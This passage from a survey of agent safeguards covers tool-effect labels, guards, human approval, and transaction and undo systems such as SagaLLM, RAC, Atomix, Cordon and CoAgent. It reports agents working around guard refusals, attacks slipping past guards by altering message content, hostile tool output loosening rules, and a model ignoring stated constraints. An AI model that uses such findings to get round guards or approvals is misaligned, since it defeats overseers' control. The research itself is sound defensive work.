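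Writing a rule for each combination of tools isn't practical either, since Toolathlon's 600 tools form nearly 180,000 pairs. If each tool has a label for its effects, one rule such as "private data must not reach a tool that sends data outside the company" can cover many pairs.

### Labels, code analysis and sandboxes

MCP's existing hints are optional, so a guard often has none to use. Doshi and colleagues would require every server to declare what a tool can do, how confidential its data is, and whether its output is trustworthy. The guard could then block a flow of data, allow it, require a further step or ask the user. In the calendar example, it would block private details from reaching an email and require a message to every attendee after a change. It would allow the first such message without asking, but would ask the user when private details might be needed.

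Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model, using software that searches every possible run up to a fixed length. The software quickly found a leak without the rules and found none with them. Under the rules, the modeled agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. They didn't run a working agent, so the test doesn't measure lost tasks or delay. They also assumed that the labels are true, and they suggest that companies use only tools from vendors they trust or certify the labels first.

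Adam and colleagues at Brown University work out a tool's effects from its code. Their software traces which parts of the code can write files or use the network, and produces a summary for the guard. In one example, the summary shows that a tool for writing files also sends usage statistics over the network, which the tool's description doesn't mention.

Code analysis can't determine which file the tool will write to, because the model chooses the path during the run. The tool's developer therefore wraps each such operation in a small sandbox that enforces limits for that call, such as "write only in this project's folder". The analysis confirms that the developer hasn't left out a sandbox or altered its limits.

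Adam and colleagues replayed saved sessions in three situations, each with an acceptable version and a harmful one:

| Protection | Acceptable versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The combined approach was the only one that made no mistakes, but the trial covered just three situations, and the researchers supplied the correct rules for each. The prototype handles tools written in Rust, which is easier to analyse than Python or JavaScript. It also can't trace what a request does inside another company's service, so for `issue_refund` it could report that the tool contacts the payment company, but not that the request moves money.

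### Asking a person

Some harnesses let the user make the final decision on whether a call runs. This is easy to build, and the user may know things that no rule covers, but it works only if users read what they approve.

Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an article from a software vendor, gives figures from Anthropic's announcement of a new default mode for its coding agent, Claude Code. People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests, though that could be reasonable if nearly all the requests were safe. Anthropic published these figures alongside a trial with 1,053 paid testers.

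People did better in a browser game where they approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, collected 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs. The average player missed a third of the threats, and 7% approved everything. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, so most of the threats they missed were less obvious.

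The game probably overstates how well people spot threats, because its players knew that it was a test and about a third of the commands were threats. Someone who has approved 500 harmless requests in a row has much less reason to look closely at the next one.

Asking for approval less often should help. In Progent, only 6% of rule changes needed approval, and successful attacks fell to zero when a person reviewed the first set of rules and every change that loosened them. However, that reviewer's task was to look for inappropriate rules, which is a better situation than being interrupted while trying to finish other work. It would make sense for the lamp shop to pay small refunds within the policy automatically and send unusual ones to an employee, along with the order, the price and the policy result.

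### Wrong rules and hidden consequences

A guard moves part of the problem from the agent to whoever writes the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees hold only if the rules are correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when they write them. Automatic updates can also loosen the rules when a tool returns hostile text. Progent's solver detects this, but someone still has to reject the change.

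Models can write useful rules, but not reliable ones. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from a description of the agent and some examples. The rules caught 87% of risky code and prevented the violation in five of eight driving scenarios. Some protected only the files named in the examples, while others were too broad, such as a rule against dangerous pouring that also stopped a robot from watering a plant. Models newer than o1 make similar mistakes. In one Sapien test, the generated rule used the name "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury".

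An agent can often work around a rule that is too strict. On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of Sapien's refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, they followed only 17 of 54 refusals with an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. There, the guard had usually blocked the one action the user wanted, such as sending a particular email.

A person can review a model's rules before anyone relies on them. Zhang and colleagues had software draft a list of the facts that each of 12 tools depends on. The drafts covered 46% of the necessary facts at first, and all of them after automatic repairs and an expert's sign-off, which took less than a minute per tool. Such review seems practical for a shop with four tools, but much less so for an assistant whose rules change with every request.

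Even correct rules cover only what the guard can inspect. Most of the attacks that got past Sapien changed the content of a file or message, and no simple rule could determine whether that content was what the user wanted. A tool that runs any Python program is harder still to check. Tiffany and colleagues switched off such a tool in their Toolathlon tests and recommend narrow tools like `issue_refund`. The general web command in the PocketOS deletion poses the same problem.

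Even a narrow call can have effects that the guard doesn't detect, such as a second payment when the network delivers an approved refund request twice. A guard may also refuse a call after earlier ones have already made changes. Adam and colleagues suggest treating all the calls for one request as a transaction, so that either all of their changes take effect or none do.

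## Trials of transactions and undo

A guard can block the next call but can't reverse calls that have already run. When a job fails halfway, someone has to finish it or clean up. Databases have done this automatically for decades, and several research teams have adapted database methods to agents.

### From database transactions to sagas

A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. When a bank moves 40 dollars between two accounts, its database subtracts the money from one and adds it to the other. Other programs cannot read either change until the transaction commits, and committing makes both permanent. If something fails before the commit, the database restores the old balances.

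This works because one system controls all the data. But the shop's assistant deals with a payment company and an email provider, and neither will restore its earlier records if a later step fails. Long transactions also delay shorter ones that need the same data, and an agent may spend minutes on a job.

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of short transactions, each of which commits by itself and has a compensating transaction. If one transaction fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for the earlier ones in reverse order. The order matters because later transactions can depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that creates a folder and puts a file in it may have to remove the file before it can remove the folder.

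Suppose the customer with the broken lamp wants a replacement. The table shows two versions of the job. In one, the customer picks a model that costs 10 dollars more. In the other, the replacement costs the same and the assistant emails the delivery date.

| Stage | Version with a charge | Version with an email |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | reserve a lamp | reserve a lamp |
| Step 2 | charge 10 dollars | email "Your lamp will arrive on Tuesday" |
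| Step 3 | book a courier: refused | book a courier: refused |
| Compensate for step 2 | refund 10 dollars | email a correction |
| Compensate for step 1 | release the lamp | release the lamp |

Refunding a charge puts everyone back where they started, apart from two entries on a bank statement. Sending a corrected email doesn't undo the first one, because the customer may already have acted on it, for example by arranging to stay at home on Tuesday.

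The shop could avoid this by sending the email last, so that the assistant wouldn't have promised anything if the courier refused. But this works for only one irreversible step, since two can't both come last.

Both versions assume a clear refusal from the courier. If the booking timed out instead, the assistant might release the lamp while a courier was on the way to collect it.

### Undoing an agent's calls

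*GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal for undoing language models' actions. Users would check an action after it ran and roll it back if necessary, and the system would limit the damage actions could do.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied sagas to groups of agents. In its example, a model plans a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. Once the user approves the itinerary, SagaLLM turns it into a series of bookings, each with a matching cancellation, and records which bookings depend on which. If a flight booking fails, SagaLLM cancels the hotels and trains that depend on it and replans that part of the trip.

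SagaLLM's experiments tested planning, so they provide little evidence about undoing real effects. One task was to coordinate airport pickups with a Thanksgiving dinner. When a flight was delayed by three hours, Claude 3.7 made a new plan that left the oven unattended and moved dinner from 6:00 to 6:30, although the instructions ruled out both. To prevent such errors, SagaLLM saves the constraints outside the conversation and has separate agents check each plan against them.

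Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, let the agent choose its own steps and put the undo in ordinary code. RAC logs every tool call. When one fails, it does the following:

1. It retries the call if the error looks temporary.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for an alternative tool.
3. If that fails too, it compensates for the completed calls, starting with the most recent.
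4. It tells the agent what failed and what it has undone.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with an ordinary agent, running each task three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The published SagaLLM code didn't run, so they tested a version they had repaired.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning task that lists the possible failures | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
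| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book three flights, but the third always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The last task is the closest to the saga above, because the agent has to cancel the first two flights. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, none of the four methods, including RAC, succeeded at it. RAC used the model to find the right cancellation tool and its arguments, so the undo still depended partly on the model. Three runs per task are too few to measure the differences precisely.

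On the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, RAC and SagaLLM both had success rates between 97% and 100%, but the benchmark also counts a proper handoff to a person as a success. RAC completed 99% of the telephone support tasks, while SagaLLM completed only 2%.

Trofimov and Novikov point out that RAC doesn't solve the problem of unknown outcomes. If `issue_refund` timed out after issuing the refund, RAC might treat the timeout as a temporary error and issue the refund again.

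### Holding effects back

An agent system can avoid some undoing by delaying effects until the rest of the job has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) runs reversible actions at once and compensates for them if the job fails, but holds irreversible actions, such as emails, until the job commits. Before committing, it stops adding calls to the group and waits until no earlier work on the same resources is pending.

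If the assistant writes its email before the refund goes through, Atomix reports that the email is queued. If the refund then fails, Atomix discards the email, so the customer never receives its false promise.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with jobs that would fail for one of five reasons, such as a tool error or a timeout. Each job included an email that should not go out.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
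|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restore a saved state and try again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool labelled incorrectly | 300 |

All these methods delivered all 500 emails in jobs that succeeded. Two other methods also stopped every wrong email, but one needed 30 lines of code per tool and the other needed 50, compared with 17 for Atomix.

Atomix had less of an advantage in recovering from faults. On τ-bench's retail tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault on each call, agents using Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. Agents that restored a saved state finished 16, and those using sagas or the other alternatives finished at most 2. The researchers built all the alternatives themselves and did not test the commercial products that use similar methods.

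Someone also has to decide which calls belong to one transaction. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating groups of agents, describes transactions ranging from a single tool call to a whole subtask. If the shop treated each call as a transaction, the email could go out before the refund failed. If it treated a whole day's refunds as one transaction, the first customer would wait all day for an email. It seems sensible to use one transaction for each refund and its email.

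*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays more of the agent's effects. The agent edits a temporary copy of its files, and messages and other outside effects wait in a queue called an outbox. Cordon records which results influenced each change or message, then checks the whole job before making anything permanent. In the paper's example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message for colleagues. Cordon can block the message because its content came from the log, even if the key no longer appears in it.

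Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky jobs involving harms such as leaked secrets and mass deletions. An unprotected agent did harm in all 45. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. But they tried only one of nine kinds of existing defence on each job, so a company that combined several might stop more than 14. They also built the jobs around risks that Cordon checks for.

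The average job took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds when all approval requests were granted and 23.6 seconds when all were refused. Token use fell by about a quarter, mainly because Cordon stopped long, unsafe runs early, so ordinary work might not save as much. On samples of ordinary tasks from τ-bench and Terminal-Bench, agents did about equally well with and without Cordon.

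Cordon also undid local changes more completely than Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code. The test covered five kinds of failed job, each run three times. With Cordon, the agent could continue correctly in all 15 cases. Git's standard reset left stray files behind, and the agent could not continue correctly in any of them. When Git's clean-up command was added, the agent could continue correctly in 12.

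Cordon blocks commands from using the network by default and can limit them to a list of approved sites. This might have stopped the `curl` request that deleted PocketOS's database, but only if Railway's address hadn't been on the list.

Delaying effects is a problem when the agent needs to see what an action does. An agent repairing a live system may have to apply a change to find out whether the fault has gone, because a simulated result can't show this. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) takes a less restrictive approach for agents that work with data. It treats each round of exploring, running and checking as a transaction and passes on only the updates that pass the check.

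### Several agents changing the same system

Two agents can each do their job correctly and still leave a system in a bad state. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an example on a live group of servers. One agent had to replace a faulty version of a piece of software wherever it was running, and another had to create a trial copy of one of the affected services. The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the copying agent read the version number before the repair. Both reported success, but the new copy was running the faulty version.

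Databases often prevent this by locking data or by making a transaction start again after a conflict. Both methods are expensive when a job takes minutes. CoAgent instead uses the agents' ability to revise their own work:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent gives each one a place in a fixed order.
2. The agents work at the same time, and most changes take effect at once.
3. If an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether its work needs correcting.
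4. If two changes to the same thing happen in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the misplaced one and puts them in the right order.
5. An agent can use a tool that has no undo only when every agent ahead of it has finished.

In the server example, the second agent learned about the repair and corrected the version in its copy. The two jobs took 32.8 seconds when run at the same time, compared with 50.2 seconds when run one after the other.

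Lyu and colleagues ran ten pairs of tasks ten times each, with the second task in each pair designed to conflict with the first. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Compared with running the agents one at a time, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast but used 15% more tokens and had a success rate about 5% lower. Locking was barely faster than running one agent at a time, and restarting after conflicts was slower and used 83% more tokens. In each of CoAgent's five failures, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered.

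Every CoAgent tool that makes a reversible change first saves what the undo will need. For example, a tool that deletes a database copies it first. A separate agent, which can inspect the system but not change it, can build tools when they're needed. Over 71 server-maintenance tasks, it built 25 tools. Of these, 12 made changes, and all 12 had a working undo.

### Taking order and retries away from the model

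Durable workflow engines, such as Temporal, AWS Step Functions, Restate and DBOS, run steps that a developer has set out in advance. The engine saves the result of each step, so if the server crashes after `check_policy`, the engine can continue with `issue_refund` without repeating the look-ups. A model might still judge a customer's photo or write the email, but it can't skip the policy check or decide to issue a second refund.

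A crash after the payment but before the engine saves its result still leaves the outcome unknown. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that such systems rely on idempotency keys and compensations to handle these failures.

With a fixed task graph, a model can write the plan but can't freely change it during the run. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, found that 42 of 70 open-source agent projects let the model choose each step as it goes. Wei argues that this hides the dependencies between steps, sets no limit on retries and makes it hard to reconstruct which plan the agent was following. In Wei's design, a graph states which steps must finish before others can start. After a failure, the software first retries the step, then repairs part of the plan, and asks for a new plan only if both fail.

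Wei didn't build or test the design, but cites encouraging results from two related systems. Routine, which uses structured plans, raised accuracy on multi-step tool calls from 41% to 96% in company settings. Another system, which gives each part of a plan its own short context, used up to 82% fewer tokens. Neither figure isolates the effect of forbidding changes to the plan.

Perera and colleagues provide the best evidence for letting the agent adapt. On the planning task that listed its possible failures, SagaLLM used 250,000 tokens and took almost 11 minutes. RAC needed 10,000 tokens and 15 seconds, and an ordinary agent did about as well. Unexpected failures could make planning use far more tokens. On the task with permanent breakdowns, when the researchers removed SagaLLM's limits, it planned ten times, made 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used 5 million tokens before giving up.

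SagaLLM plans each job separately, whereas a developer can write a workflow once and use it for thousands of refunds. The results are therefore a warning about having a model plan and replan each job, and don't show that fixed workflows have high overhead. But a fixed workflow can't handle a request that its developer didn't foresee, which is an objection Chang and Geng make to existing workflow engines.

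The lamp shop could use both, with a fixed workflow behind the single `refund_order` tool and an agent that decides when to call it.

### Effects that remain after an undo

Two of the limits from Trofimov and Novikov's theory still apply. No agent system can undo an outsider's reaction, or guarantee without the services' help that several irreversible actions all happen together. None of the agent systems they compared controls such reactions, and none covers all eight anomalies in their catalogue.

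Even a successful undo can come too late. If the assistant reserves the last lamp in stock and releases it ten minutes later when the courier refuses the delivery, another customer may already have seen "out of stock" and bought a lamp elsewhere. Atomix has this problem with every reversible action it runs immediately, because outsiders can see the effect before the job commits.

Compensation can also cost money or fail, as when a hotel charges a cancellation fee or its cancellation service is down. Atomix reports such cases as unresolved so that a person can deal with them. After a crash, Cordon won't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed.

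### What the systems must know about each tool

| System | What it does with effects | What someone must supply for each tool |
|---|---|---|
| GoEX | lets them happen, then offers an undo | a way to reverse the action, or limits on the damage |
| SagaLLM | undoes them if the job fails | a compensating action |
| RAC | logs all calls and undoes completed ones | the undo tool and how to fill in its arguments |
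| Atomix | holds back irreversible effects and undoes reversible ones | the kind of effect, the resources involved, an idempotency key and any undo |
| Cordon | holds back local changes and outside effects; logs some that it can't control | what the tool reads, changes and sends, and when it needs approval |
| CoAgent | lets most happen at once, reorders them when necessary and holds back those with no undo | what the tool reads and changes, and any undo |

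SagaLLM and RAC can use a language model to find the undo, which saves work but may produce the wrong answer. If RAC finds no undo for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that harmless operations, such as printing a line of text, wouldn't cause errors. But RAC also treats `email_customer` as harmless, so it could report a complete rollback after the customer had read the email.

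Wrong information can also defeat the other systems, as the incorrect label on the email tool did with Atomix. In another test, Mohammadi and colleagues listed too few of the resources that some tools used, and 66 of 200 runs broke a rule the system should have enforced. Listing too many is safer because it only makes agents wait for each other more often. CoAgent's guarantee also depends on tools changing only what they declare and on agents responding correctly to notifications.

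MCP's standard annotations can't fully express any of the properties that Trofimov and Novikov consider necessary to rule out their eight anomalies. RAC adds an annotation, `x-compensation-tool`, which can identify `cancel_flight` as the undo for `book_flight`. The annotation doesn't indicate whether the airline gives a full refund or how long the customer has to cancel. If the airline gives full refunds only on the day of booking, `cancel_flight` could stop being a full undo before the rest of the trip falls through.
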